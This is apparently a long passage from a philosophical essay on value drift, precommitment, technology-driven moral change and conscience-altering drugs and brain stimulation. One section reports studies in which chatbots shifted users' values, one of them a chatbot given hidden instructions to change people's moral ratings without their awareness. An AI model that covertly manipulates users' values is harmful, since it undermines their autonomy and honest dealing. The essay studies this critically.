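- At 12%, he stops, because one more pill would take him all the way to 6%.

There are further stopping places every six percentage points up to 96%. The original Gandhi can therefore take four pills, collect $4 million and rely on his later self to refuse the fifth.

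This solution depends on exactly where the offer ends. If the offer ended at 4% instead of zero, the stopping places would be 4%, 10%, 16% and so on up to 100%, and Daniel ought to refuse the first pill. Nobody can predict a real drug's effect on character that precisely. The reasoning also assumes that the pills don't make him care less about what his later selves will do. If he looks ahead mainly because he worries about letting people down, a few weak doses may make him stop looking ahead.

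### Binding and resolve

Suppose Daniel feels too guilty to face his brother, but five weak doses would let him phone. He fears that after five he will want the rest. To use invented numbers again, he now values stopping after five doses at 10, taking none at 8, and continuing to the full effect at 2.

| What Daniel does | Value by his present values |
|---|---|
| Looks ahead and refuses the first dose | 8 |
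| Takes five doses while his wife locks up the rest, which costs him 1 in embarrassment | 9 |
| Resolves to take five and keeps to it | 10 |
| Resolves to take five and carries on | 2 |

If r is the chance that he keeps his resolution, relying on it is worth 10r + 2(1 − r) = 2 + 8r. Relying on it is better than refusing the drug only if r is above 3/4, and better than involving his wife only if r is above 7/8.

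Getting his wife to lock up the tablets is a form of binding, or precommitment. Andreou explains in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* that such devices can change either a person's future options or their incentives. Pettigrew could install an app that logs him off after five minutes. Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without going to them.

A promise sometimes serves the same purpose. In the encyclopedia's example, a woman who hates breaking promises can make herself save for retirement by promising a friend she will. Daniel can't rely on that method, because the drug weakens the guilt that would make him keep the promise. A man taking the pill that strengthens guilt is more likely to keep such a promise, since each dose makes him more reluctant to break his word. He could still talk himself into continuing the pill if he came to feel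 that stopping was selfish.

Daniel's wife also has to decide whether to obey him if he changes his mind. Kis (2009), in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, gives the usual justification for binding. Odysseus is lucid when he orders his crew to tie him to the mast, and he expects to be out of his mind when he begs for release, so the crew carry out his real will by ignoring his pleas. In his Tanner Lectures, the economist Thomas Schelling recalls a scene from a film of *Moby Dick* in which three sailors hold Ahab down while the ship's blacksmith burns his stump to seal it. Ahab pleads with them to stop, but his terror will pass, and he needs the treatment.

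Binding someone in advance is harder to justify when their change of mind will last. Kis discusses the philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who objects to treating a constitution as a nation's way of tying itself to the mast, because a later majority that disagrees with the founders has a different opinion and hasn't gone mad. Similarly, if Daniel calmly asks for a sixth dose next spring, his wife can't dismiss his request as raving. The wife of Parfit's Russian faces the same difficulty.

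Waldron suggests that a compulsory delay would be enough to deal with temporary panics. Making Daniel wait a week would protect him from a decision made on a bad evening, but if his values had changed for good, he would ask again when the week ended. Pettigrew adds that binding oneself in advance takes away an option the later self wants. This may reduce that self's autonomy even if the person as a whole is directing his own life.

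Resolute choice means adopting the plan that is best by your present preferences and then sticking to it, without locks or penalties. You lose nothing by it when it works. Pettigrew objects that it seems to forbid acting on new preferences. A woman who chose the best plan for her whole life at twenty would still have to follow it at sixty, and he sees no reason to give "the dead hand of the past" so much control.

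Michael Bratman's version is more flexible. He thinks rational people generally stick to their plans, partly because they consider whether they would later regret abandoning them. The self-torturer should keep to a plan to stop at a low setting, since he will bitterly regret going on. But Gandhi at zero will regret nothing, and under Bratman's condition this would count in favour of giving up the plan, even though his lack of regret is part of the damage.

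### Schelling fences

Alexander's remedy is to choose a line in advance and make it hard to cross. He calls this line a Schelling fence because it is built on a Schelling point, an option people settle on without discussion because it stands out. For example, two friends who lose each other in a railway station might both wait under the clock.

He illustrates the idea with a computer game he wants to stop playing at midnight. At midnight, ten more minutes seem worthwhile, and at 12:10 so do another ten. To stop, he has to see that he is choosing between stopping at midnight and playing all night, because no later time stands out as clearly. Midnight is arbitrary, since playing one minute longer would do little harm, but he needs a line he can recognise and keep to.

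Five pills is a less obvious place to stop than none. Gandhi at 95% will ask why he should stop at five, and he will want to set his own limit at 90%. The original Gandhi could answer that 95% is the lowest level he is sure about, but the Gandhi at 95% cares less about that certainty. Alexander suggests that Gandhi swear an oath to stop at five or, if he doesn't trust himself, give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth.

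If the pills affect only Gandhi's reluctance to kill, his oath might hold. Daniel's drug weakens the motive that would hold him to an oath, so he needs an enforcer whose values the drug doesn't change. If Gandhi's friend took the same pills at the same rate, he would lose interest in the fence as quickly as Gandhi did. The friend also has to be hard to bribe, since Gandhi now has $5 million.

The threat is also weak because the friend can destroy the possessions only once. Gandhi at 95% would weigh losing them against the whole $5 million he expects to earn on the way down to 90%, not just the next $1 million. The threat would also have little force against someone who owns very little, as the real Gandhi did. As long as Daniel's wife has the only key, she doesn't need a threat that outweighs the temptation.

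### What a fence keeps out

The main objection to committing in advance to stop at a certain point is that it prevents people from learning as well as from being corrupted. Small steps can improve a person's values as well as worsen them. A callous man who takes weak doses of the pill that strengthens guilt may become decent through a series of changes that each seem harmless to him. If he could foresee this at the start, he might commit to stopping after the second dose.

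People can change for the better in the same way without drugs. Imagine a father in 1900 who is sure that women shouldn't vote. He lets his daughter go to university because she is clever, is proud when she speaks at a public meeting, and ends up marching beside her for women's suffrage. If he had foreseen the march, he might have kept her at home. Earlier generations would have committed in advance to rejecting religious tolerance, the abolition of slavery and votes for women, and many would have felt as certain as Gandhi does about murder. Huckleberry Finn could likewise have sworn never to help a runaway slave.

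Trying to prevent only the bad changes doesn't help, since the father would have thought he was doing that. The case for tying up Odysseus depends on his judging better before he hears the song than while he hears it. Over forty years of ordinary life, we usually have no reason to assume that the earlier self judges better.

The objection seems decisive against permanent restrictions on changing people's moral opinions, but it is much weaker against a limit on a drug. A man who has agreed to take only five doses can still change his mind about promises by reading, arguing and meeting people, though not by taking a sixth dose. The limit may still have a drawback for him, because a man with severe scruples might need ten doses before he can think clearly about his brother.

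Some limits can also be moved without leading to further changes. Alexander points out that parts of Europe have banned Holocaust denial for years without general alarm about free speech. He thinks a slope is slippery only when one step makes people less willing or less able to resist later ones. By this test, Daniel has more reason to limit the guilt drug than his conversations with people who think he is too hard on himself, because those conversations leave him free to disagree.

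### Rules about the kind of change

People could restrict how their values change rather than which values they may end up with. Kis defends a similar idea for constitutions. Citizens who disagree about which laws are right can still commit to a procedure if they have evidence that it is more likely than the alternatives to produce right decisions. That evidence can't come from the disputed decisions themselves. Kis argues, for example, that elected representatives have more time and money than ordinary voters to learn about complicated questions.

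Daniel could make it a rule to take more of the drug only after he has heard from his brother how the past month went and has explained his reasons to his wife. This makes a badly informed decision less likely without requiring him to decide in advance how much guilt is right. If his wife is allowed to refuse when his reasons seem poor, she has far more power than Odysseus's crew, who only carried out instructions. That makes it easier for the two of them to learn from experience but makes Daniel more dependent on her judgement.

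*Self-modification, morality, and drugs* suggests judging a change by what it removes. We could correct the false alarms of conscience and keep the true ones, much as a person with hay fever takes a drug to stop her body from reacting to pollen but wouldn't switch off her whole immune system. Engineers likewise adjust their night-time alarms so that they don't go off for nothing, but don't disconnect them. The woman who left her strict church could get rid of her guilt about working on Sundays. Daniel could reduce the guilt that keeps him awake over one broken promise, but should keep enough to bother him when he is about to break the next.

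Daniel has difficulty telling which guilty feelings are false alarms, because he has no separate test for undeserved guilt. One reader of the essay asks what happens if you silence a feeling and then change your mind. Someone who decides that eating meat is fine, and removes her disgust at slaughter, will have lost a useful warning if she later decides that eating meat is wrong. This is a reason to turn feelings down rather than remove them.

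Another rule would allow any change that leaves a person able to recognise objections to it and act on them. Daniel could change his mind through argument or friendship, but he couldn't take a strong dose of the guilt drug. The father's change of mind about votes for women would be allowed, since he could still have listened to the other side while he marched. But people would argue about how to apply the rule. An elder of the strict church might say that university damages the ability to recognise objections, and point to graduates who no longer see anything wrong with working on a Sunday.

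Daniel could still use the rule to prepare for the day he asks for a sixth dose. He could give his wife the tablets and a list of the reasons that would justify taking more. "I still can't bring myself to phone him" might be on the list, while "I can't see what the fuss was about" would not. But he would have to write the list while he was still sleeping badly, and he might leave out a good reason he would have thought of after a week's rest.

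## How fast technological change can outpace judgement

Daniel's wife can lock up his tablets because they both know he is taking something that changes his conscience. But people usually don't realise that something they are starting to use will change their values. People buy a telephone to talk to their relatives, or take a contraceptive to avoid a pregnancy, and fifty years later their grandchildren think differently about privacy or sex. Philosophers call this technomoral change, meaning a change in moral beliefs, practices or values that technology causes. No one has to intend the change, and the people who buy the telephone never decide whether they want their grandchildren to think differently about privacy.

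Much of this change counts as value drift because hardly anyone assesses it, though the results may be good. If new technologies arrive faster than they used to, people may fall further behind in judging how those technologies affect them. This depends on how technologies change values and how long it takes to judge the result.

### How technologies change values

The historian Lynn White argued that the stirrup helped to create the feudal system, an argument retold in *Technology and moral change* (Danaher and Sætra, 2022). Before the stirrup, a mounted warrior relied on his own strength to stay on the horse, and he could rarely carry both a weapon and a shield. The stirrup steadied him, and knights began to decide battles. Large estates grew up to supply them with food and other resources, and new norms developed about rank, property and chivalry. Some historians think White exaggerates.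 But if he is even partly right, commanders who only wanted better cavalry helped to bring about a moral code they had never considered.

Danaher and Sætra describe what people believe to be right, which may differ from what is right. They count a change as moral only if it is systematic and widespread, and people talk about it in moral terms and respond with feelings such as pride, guilt or shame. If a technology changed what most people feel guilty about, that change would therefore count as moral, even if nobody took a drug.

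Technologies can change morality by giving people new choices. Before mobile phones, a man who was late home had an excuse for not ringing his wife. Now he has to decide whether to ring, and she may be hurt if he doesn't. Technologies can also change how people see things. An ultrasound scan shows a foetus as separate from its mother, and the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek argues that this encourages people to regard it as an independent being with rights.

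Danaher and Sætra identify four ways technology is changing how people value truth and trust. The table gives simple examples of each.

| What the technology does | Example | What people may come to think |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the costs or benefits of getting something valued | Checking a fact takes seconds instead of a trip to the library | Repeating a rumour is careless |
| Lets people substitute a closely related value | A camera records whether the builder did the work | Proof matters more than being able to take someone's word |
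| Makes something valued seem scarce or abundant | Forged videos become common | A reliable witness is precious |
| Weakens the gatekeepers who controlled access to it | Anyone can publish news without an editor | An editor's approval is no mark of truth |

Substitution could affect conscience directly. Suppose Daniel's brother can track Daniel's phone and see on Saturday morning whether Daniel is on his way. The brother no longer has to trust him, and can ring someone else in time. Daniel may still feel guilty if he doesn't turn up, but less depends on his guilt. If everyone could check on everyone else like this, parents might take less trouble to teach their children to be trustworthy.

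Van de Poel and Kudina (2022), in *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change*, follow the American philosopher John Dewey in treating values as tools that people bring from earlier experience and use to evaluate new situations. A new technology can create what Dewey called an indeterminate situation, in which people feel that something is wrong but can't yet say what. They use their judgement to work out what the problem is, try a solution suggested by the values they already have, and try again if it fails. Along the way they may apply an old value differently, revise it, or arrive at a new one.

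Van de Poel and Kudina mention glass office doors. The staff behind them may feel uneasy without knowing why. If they talk about it, they may conclude that being watched all day invades their privacy, which they had previously associated with their homes. Or they may get used to the doors, and come to suspect that a colleague who wants a solid one has something to hide. Their values change in both cases, but only the first change involves a judgement. Which one happens depends largely on whether they examine their unease before it wears off.

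### The contraceptive pill

The contraceptive pill is the most familiar example of technomoral change. According to some scholars whom Danaher and Sætra cite, cheap and effective contraception made sex outside marriage less risky, so more people were willing to have it. On this account, it lost much of its stigma as it became common, without anyone having to show that the old rule was wrong.

Even if that is what happened, people may have changed for different reasons. Imagine two mothers in 1955, Ruth and Helen, who both forbid their daughters to sleep with their boyfriends. Ruth fears a pregnancy would ruin her daughter's prospects. Helen thinks sex belongs in marriage, whatever its consequences. By 1975 neither of them objects. The pill gave Ruth a reason to change her mind, just as finding the yellow box empty gives someone a reason to lose interest in it. The pill gave Helen no such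 reason, and she may simply have got used to what her neighbours' daughters were doing. A survey would record the same change in both women, although only Ruth can justify hers by appealing to what she cared about in 1955.

It is also uncertain how much of the change the pill caused. Van de Poel's *Understanding value change* (2022) calls its effect on sexual morality "alleged". He thinks value change follows no general laws, and that no single force, such as technology or class struggle, always drives it. A good explanation has to show why particular people acted as they did in their own circumstances.

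American regulators approved the contraceptive pill in 1960, but many states did not let young unmarried women have it without their parents' consent until the late 1960s or the 1970s. Economists have used the differences between states to estimate the pill's effects. Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz concluded in *The Power of the Pill* (2002) that it helped young women to marry later and train for professions such as law and medicine. Caitlin Myers re-examined the state laws in *The Power of Abortion Policy* (2017) and found little sign that access to the pill affected when women married or had children, whereas access to legal abortion had large effects.

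These findings are about marriages and births. The causes of people's attitudes are even harder to trace, because more women were going to university in the same years and churches were losing influence in many Western countries. People whose views had already relaxed may also have pressed for easier access to the pill, in which case the change in values came first.

Another possibility is that fewer people changed their minds than it appears. Van de Poel describes what the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri calls pluralistic ignorance, in which people obey a rule they privately reject because each thinks the others believe in it. Her example is female genital cutting in countries such as Sudan and Burkina Faso, where the practice remains widespread although surveys find low support for it. If many people in 1955 privately saw little wrong with sex before marriage, the pill may have helped them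 discover that others agreed. Public morality could then have changed within a few years without much change in anyone's values.

### What speed adds

However much the pill contributed to changes in courtship, the first women to take it could not have judged those changes in advance. A woman in 1961 could find out within months whether the pill made her feel sick, but not what courtship would be like once most women took it, because that depended on what other people did. Effects of this kind appear only after a technology is in general use and people have arranged their lives around it. If it takes forty years to spread, some of these effects will appear while many people can still easily decline it, but if it takes four, most people will have adopted it before anyone knows what the effects are.

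People may also still be assessing one change when the next arrives. As an invented example, suppose a technology that changes values arrives every 2 years, starting now, and people need 10 years to assess each one and can assess only one at a time.

| Period | Changes that have arrived | Changes people have assessed | Changes still unassessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 years | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| First 20 years | 10 | 2 | 8 |
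| First 40 years | 20 | 4 | 16 |

If a new technology arrives every two years and people take ten years to assess each one, one at a time, the backlog grows by 1/2 − 1/10 = 0.4 technologies a year, and the wait for a verdict grows with it. The nth technology arrives in year 2(n − 1), and people finish assessing it in year 10n, so the wait is 8n + 2 years. That is 10 years for the first technology and 82 years for the tenth, by which time hardly anyone will remember life without it.

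A backlog forms when changes come faster than they can be assessed. Changes every 2 years would cause none if each took only 1 year to assess, but even changes every 50 years would cause one if each took a century. The illustration may be too gloomy, because five research groups working in parallel could keep up if they could study the changes separately. Often they couldn't. If phones and dating sites spread among the same teenagers in the same decade, it is hard to tell which of them changed how the teenagers think about friendship. However, many technologies, such as a better tin-opener, hardly affect values and wouldn't take ten years to assess.

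Judging a change also requires someone who can compare the old values with the new ones. Daniel at least has a brother who hasn't taken the pill. When a technology changes nearly everyone's values, it is as if his brother, his wife and the neighbours had all taken it too. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites the political scientist Ronald Inglehart's view that early experience shapes people's core values, so a society's values change as new generations replace old ones. If he is right, many of the people who could defend the old values die without being persuaded to give them up, and the people who outlive them have known only the new ones. Others adapt to the change and, like Daniel, remember their old feelings but no longer have them.

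A fast change has an advantage here, because most adults who live through a change that takes ten years remember how things were before and can say what they miss. People are poor at remembering what they used to think, but nobody lives through all of a change that takes a century, so afterwards no one can compare the two periods from memory.

Competition can also take away the time people need to judge. Robert Sparrow describes an "enhanced rat race" in *Enhancement and Obsolescence* (2015). Suppose parents can enhance their children's abilities before birth, and the methods keep improving. Each year's children are then more able than the last. By her early twenties, a woman who had the best enhancement available when she was born may be losing out on jobs to younger applicants. Her abilities have not declined, but employers want the best applicant. Parents who refuse enhancement would put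 their child even further behind. Sparrow concludes that it may be rational to prefer a ban on enhancements whose competitive disadvantages outweigh their absolute benefits.

His argument is about abilities, but it can be extended to conscience. Suppose Daniel sells insurance, and the guilt drug makes it easier to sell people policies they don't need. A salesman who takes it alone wins commission at the others' expense, but if they all take it, none of them gains on the rest and their customers are worse off. Daniel might understand this and still take the drug because he has a mortgage to pay. The faster his colleagues take it up, the less time he has to see what it does to them. This pressure exists only where people compete, so a drug that deepens people's enjoyment of music wouldn't create it.

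### Measured shifts after talking to a chatbot

There is little direct evidence on whether new technologies are changing people's values faster than people can judge the changes. Some of the most relevant evidence is about chatbots built on large language models. These chatbots spread within a few years, and many people now ask them for personal advice.

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested whether a short conversation with a chatbot changes which values people put first. They gave 200 American adults three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city or stay where one's partner is happy. For each dilemma, participants wrote advice and then filled in a questionnaire about their own values. Before advising on the second, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers had instructed the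 chatbots to help people think without recommending anything or arguing for any value. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text that restated considerations already in the dilemma.

The researchers scored how far each person put personal values, such as achievement and independence, ahead of social ones, such as tradition and care for others. They then calculated

effect of conversation = change among those who talked − change among those who read.

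Right after the conversation, the effect was between 0.31 and 0.43 points towards personal values on a 1-to-6 scale (*d* = 0.37 to 0.51). After the third dilemma, which everyone tackled without AI, it was between −0.06 and +0.08, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The effect faded within about six minutes, the time people spent on that last part. About a third of the gap closed because the people who had only read the text drifted towards personal values too, and the rest because the chatbot users moved back.

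The effect came mainly from higher ratings for values such as success. People's ratings of their concern for others hardly fell. The conversations with the chatbots took nearly four minutes longer than the reading, and the extra time to think may account for part of the effect. How much people liked or trusted the chatbot did not predict how far their answers moved, which suggests that their opinion of it would not have helped them notice its influence.

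A chatbot instructed to persuade may have a longer effect. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral certain acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. The participants discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that avoided discussing morality. The persuasive chatbot argued for a lower rating if the participant's rating was above 5 and for a higher one if it was below 5. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated the acts again.

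| What the chatbot did | Rating before | Rating just after | Rating two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Kept off morality (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Both shifts were statistically significant and remained after two weeks. Teng and colleagues say the effect grew over that time, but the increase was not significant. They also infer that people were unaware of the persuasion from the fact that people found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing. This is weaker evidence than asking people directly.

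The study's design makes the size of the effect hard to judge. The persuasive chatbot nearly always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, but extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people answer twice, because some were extreme by chance. The comparison ratings started near the middle on average, so they are a poor guide to how much movement to expect from chance alone. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation. Even so, people's views on how severely to punish the acts did not shift consistently. The study also measured verdicts on particular acts rather than broader values, and a woman who becomes more relaxed about one manager's nepotism may value fairness as much as she did before.

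These were experiments, and people may use chatbots differently in ordinary life. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Among other things, the researchers looked for people who handed their moral judgement to the chatbot, for example by repeatedly asking it who was right in a quarrel and accepting its verdicts. Severe cases, in which someone did this systematically, made up between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations. That is rare, but at that rate a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 10,000 to 100,000 severe cases daily.

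The classification was fairly rough. More than 95% of the AI's ratings were within one level of a human's, but there were only four levels, and rating everything "mild" would come within one level of every human rating except "severe".

People can ask a chatbot for moral verdicts without their values changing, let alone changing for the worse, so the researchers also looked for people whose value judgements the chatbot had distorted. They counted a case only if the person had adopted a moral view from the conversation and later regretted or disowned it because of the chatbot's influence. If the person had thought about the new view and felt that it truly represented their values, the researchers treated it as moral learning. They detected no distorted value judgements in the sample.

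This is again the test of later approval, so someone whose values a chatbot had thoroughly changed could be mistaken for someone who had learned something. Sharma and colleagues point out that they would also miss anyone who had regrets but never went back to the conversation to say so. We therefore can't use their result to estimate how often people's values changed.

They also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users chose to rate. Users gave a thumbs up more often than usual to conversations with at least a moderate potential for distorting their beliefs, value judgements or actions. The few who showed signs of regretting a value judgement gave a thumbs up less often than usual. Ratings given at the time were therefore a poor warning of possible distortion, though regret was a useful one when users showed it. Conversations with this potential became more common between late 2024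 and late 2025, but the researchers can't say whether the chatbot had changed or different people were rating it.

### Stable values and slow change

Research over longer periods is somewhat reassuring. Rahman and colleagues note that a person's overall ranking of values usually changes slowly, over years, though the values that guide a particular decision vary with the situation. Van de Poel cites the social psychologist Geert Hofstede's estimate that a culture's values take 50 to 100 years to change, barring extreme events. He also cites studies that found faster changes, for instance after terrorist attacks and the financial crisis.

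In *Value stability and change during self-chosen life transitions* (2014), the psychologist Anat Bardi and colleagues followed new police recruits, students, and Poles who had moved to Britain. In all three groups, people's values already suited their new life early on, so they had probably chosen it partly because of their values. The migrants, whose lives had changed the most, showed the clearest signs of their values adjusting afterwards. Pettigrew's story about Aneri, who was expected to change her values through police work, therefore seems less typical. The findings also suggest that one new device won't change most adults' values much, though a series of technologies might eventually change daily life as much as emigrating does.

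However, stable answers can hide a change. Researchers often measure stability by checking whether the people who care most about something are still the ones who care most years later. If three friends rate privacy at 6, 5 and 4, and ten years later rate it at 4, 3 and 2, this measure shows perfect stability. The meaning of a value can also change. A woman who rated privacy at 6 in 1995, when she was thinking of her letters, might still rate it at 6 today, when a dozen companies track where she goes.

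The theory behind a questionnaire can also limit what it detects. Van de Poel explains that in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, everyone shares the same ten basic values and only their relative importance can change. Rahman and colleagues used a later version of Schwartz's questionnaire. If a technology led people to a new value, as van de Poel and Kudina think can happen, this kind of questionnaire could not record it.

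Slow change does not guarantee careful judgement either. Edmund Burke thought that long-standing arrangements contain wisdom that no single generation can fully grasp, which is a reason to be wary of rapid change. But slavery was also a long-standing arrangement, and for centuries most people who grew up with it seem to have taken it for granted. If White is right about the stirrup, feudal ideas of rank took hold over generations, and people still lived by them without assessing them first.

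Waiting also does harm when a change would be for the better. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that some practice wrongs 10,000 people a year and a new technology could end it within 5 years. If people assess the technology for 10 years before using it, the practice will wrong another 100,000. Van de Poel mentions a claim that laptops shifted the values of children in Ethiopia towards gender equality. If the claim is true, girls there would have gained little from a slower introduction.

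Change can sometimes be fast without outpacing people's judgement, because they have already made up their minds. For example, where most people privately oppose genital cutting, they mainly need to learn that their neighbours oppose it too. The practice could then end very quickly.

### Enhancement as a defence

*An Evaluative Conservative Case for Biomedical Enhancement* (John Danaher, 2016) argues that enhancing ourselves may be essential to keeping our present values, although people who worry about losing those values usually count biomedical enhancement among the threats. Danaher starts from G. A. Cohen's view that we have reason to keep valuable things that already exist, even when we could replace them with something better. He applies this to the values on which our personal, economic and political lives rest, which he thinks are threatened by technologies outside the body. For example,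 a society that admires skilled work might lose that ideal if machines did all such work better than people, but it might keep the ideal if a drug helped people learn fast enough to stay useful.

A conservative could reply that a drug acting on the brain endangers our values more than a machine does. Danaher rejects this as a general claim, and he seems right, because the danger depends largely on the drug. A drug that improved memory would leave people as able as before to object to what machines were doing to their lives, but the guilt drug would weaken one of the feelings a conservative would most want to keep.

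Sparrow's rat race is a more serious problem for Danaher. If people took drugs to keep up with machines, they would need a stronger drug each time the machines improved, and they would have to judge each new drug before they fell behind. A policy meant to protect their values would then add to the changes they had yet to assess.

### What would show that judgement is falling behind

To show that a technology was outpacing people's judgement, researchers would have to establish that it was changing their values. Its rapid spread would not be enough. They could question the same people for several years, before and after the technology reached them, and compare them with similar people whom it reached later. Suppose users' average rating for keeping promises fell from 5.0 to 4.4, while non-users' fell from 5.0 to 4.7. Researchers could attribute the extra fall of 0.3 points to the technology.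 The true effect might be larger, because non-users live among users and may pick up their values. The difference would also have to exceed the ordinary variation in people's answers and last much longer than two weeks.

To learn whether people had judged the change, researchers would then need to record people's reasons at the start and later show them their old answers, or use some similar test. If most people had noticed the shift and could defend it with reasons they would have accepted beforehand, as Ruth can, their judgement would have kept up, however fast the technology had spread. If the old answers surprised them, or they rejected those answers but couldn't say why, their judgement probably would not have kept up.

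Researchers could look for signs that the problem is getting worse by recording, for a series of technologies, when half the population had adopted each one, when good evidence of its effect on values appeared, and when giving it up became difficult. If the evidence usually appeared after giving the technology up had become difficult, and the delay grew with each new technology, that would be a strong sign that judgement was falling further behind. If the delay stayed the same, people would still be judging new technologies too late, but no later than before.

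## Trials, reversibility and outside judges

Researchers studying a new technology can compare people it has reached with people it hasn't. Daniel is only one man, but he could try the guilt drug for a month and stop, ask people who already take it, or let his brother judge. A check is less useful if the drug has altered the judgment of the person making it, because that person may not notice what the drug has changed. Someone whose judgment it hasn't altered is a better judge, although their judgment may have been poor to begin with.

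### Stopping before judging

Suppose Daniel takes the drug throughout March, stops, waits until it has left his body, and then decides whether to go back on it.

| When Daniel judges | The conscience he judges with | What he knows about life without guilt |
|---|---|---|
| February, before the drug | His usual one | Only what he can imagine |
| March, on the drug | A weakened one | What it is like at the time |
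| April, after stopping | His usual one, if it has fully returned | What he remembers or wrote down |

April looks like the best time to judge, because he would know how he behaves without guilt and the drug would no longer weaken his conscience. In March, he might write in his diary that he forgot his mother's birthday and that she'll live. The line wouldn't bother him then, but it may make him wince when he rereads it in April.

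But he may not remember March accurately. Once he is lying awake again, he may recall how well he slept and forget how he spoke to his brother. The diary helps only if he wrote down what he did, and on the drug he may not have thought a broken promise worth recording.

The drug's effects may also persist after it has left the body. A single dose of psilocybin may alter personality for years, so stopping a drug doesn't necessarily restore a person's earlier judgment. Even if the drug wears off completely, Daniel could have spent a month making excuses, and explaining an opinion can make people believe it more firmly.

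He could check for this by rating how bad he would feel about breaking a promise. Suppose he answers 8 out of 10 in February, 3 in March and 6 in April. The share of the drop that has reversed is

(April − March) / (February − March) = (6 − 3) / (8 − 3) = 60%.

The missing 40% might be a lasting effect of the drug, in which case the April judge isn't fully independent of it. Or Daniel may have learned something, for instance that his brother had forgiven him weeks earlier. The ratings can't distinguish these explanations, so Daniel would have to ask whether he now has a reason he would have accepted in February.

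Even someone who has fully returned to her earlier state may not be a good judge of the change. *The Ethics of Deep Brain Stimulation for the Treatment of Anorexia Nervosa* describes a hypothetical patient who agrees to stimulation through electrodes in her brain. During stimulation, she welcomes the change in her desires and asks for more. When it stops, she is horrified and withdraws her consent. If we always accept the patient's judgment after stimulation stops, the treatment should end. But her horror may be a symptom of the anorexia. Her earlier enthusiasm is no more reliable, because stimulating a brain region involved in reward can make someone want more stimulation without valuing it.

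Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu (2017), in *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value*, propose judging authenticity by a person's values over time instead of at a single moment. If this patient had wanted for years to finish her degree and eat with her friends, that would count for more than how she felt on either afternoon. The same approach might help a man with crushing scruples. A trial of the guilt drug can teach him what calm is like, but stopping the drug returns him to the conscience he had doubts about, and he would otherwise condemn himself for having enjoyed a calm month.

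### The patient who had to choose

Doctors in the Netherlands had to decide in which of two states a patient's views should count. Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues (2004), in *Manipulation of mental competence*, describe a 62-year-old man with severe Parkinson's disease who had been treated for three years with deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes deliver electrical pulses. The stimulation let him move but made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur and ran up serious debts, and a mood stabiliser didn't help. When the doctors adjusted the stimulation, his insight returned, but he was bedridden.

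No stimulation setting gave the patient both movement and a sound mind. He could live in a nursing home without stimulation, lucid but severely disabled, or in a psychiatric ward with it, able to move but manic. The doctors considered him competent to decide only when he wasn't being stimulated, so they asked him then. He chose stimulation and, as he wished, entered the ward under a legal order.

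Because he was asked with the stimulator off, he wasn't manic when he judged whether to accept the mania. He had also lived in both states, so he didn't have to rely on imagination alone. But his answer still wasn't free of the stimulator's influence. Without it he couldn't get out of bed, and that may have made him willing to accept almost anything to be able to move. Neither state was neutral, though he was able to weigh the options with the stimulator off.

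His choice doesn't show that he liked who he was when manic, since he may simply have accepted the mania so that he could walk. The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer suggested that he may have felt authentic with the stimulator on and alienated with it off. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* calls this speculative because it rests on her interpretation, not on anything the patient said.

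The procedure would be harder to apply to Daniel. Mania was conspicuous, and it made the Dutch patient incompetent by ordinary medical standards. On the guilt drug, Daniel could still understand the risks, compare his options and explain his decision, so a doctor would probably accept his answer without asking him to stop taking the drug first. *Manipulation of mental competence* points out that current views of competence don't account for treatments that can alter it. Even under a revised view, a doctor could still judge Daniel competent, unless competence came to include caring about the people one's decision affects.

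The Dutch patient couldn't easily reverse his choice, either. Once manic, he was no longer competent to confirm or withdraw it. To ask him again, the doctors would have had to switch off his stimulator, leaving him bedridden.

### Why reversibility reassures people

People seem to find reversible interventions more acceptable. In *Enhancing Soldiers for Future Warfare*, Evans, Gross and Shandler (2025) surveyed 149 professionals who work on enhancement or new technologies, 26% of them from the military. Each judged eight scenarios that randomly varied six features, including the type of technology, the health risk and reversibility. Respondents were significantly more likely to call a procedure ethical if it was reversible, but reversibility made little difference to whether they called it an enhancement.

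Because the features varied at random, respondents' preference for reversible procedures can't be explained by those procedures also being safer. But the scenarios concerned exoskeletons, drugs, brain implants and fitness training used to treat people or extend their abilities, not to change their conscience. Respondents also judged procedures that were described as reversible, so their answers don't show that people who can reverse a change will do so.

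Fabiano (2018) argues in *Probing the risks of moral enhancement* that deep changes to moral motivation tend to reinforce themselves and become irreversible. His example is a drug that makes people much more cooperative and therefore more willing to undergo further modifications. The guilt drug could have a similar effect. Daniel can stop taking it whenever he likes, but his main reason to stop was the thought that he is treating his brother badly, and the drug has made that thought matter less to him.

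Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) note in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, a Dutch article on the ethics of brain stimulation, that patients can stop taking tablets at once but depend largely on a doctor to adjust a stimulator. For most treatments, being able to stop by oneself is an advantage of drugs over implants. But Daniel might be safer with a supply of the guilt drug that runs out on 31 March, so that going back on it requires a fresh decision in April.

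Stopping a conscience-altering drug also can't undo what someone did while taking it. A soldier who takes a guilt-weakening drug for one tour of duty may recover his conscience fully once home, but that won't bring back anyone he wrongly killed. His recovered conscience may then make him suffer terribly, giving him a new reason to take the drug again.

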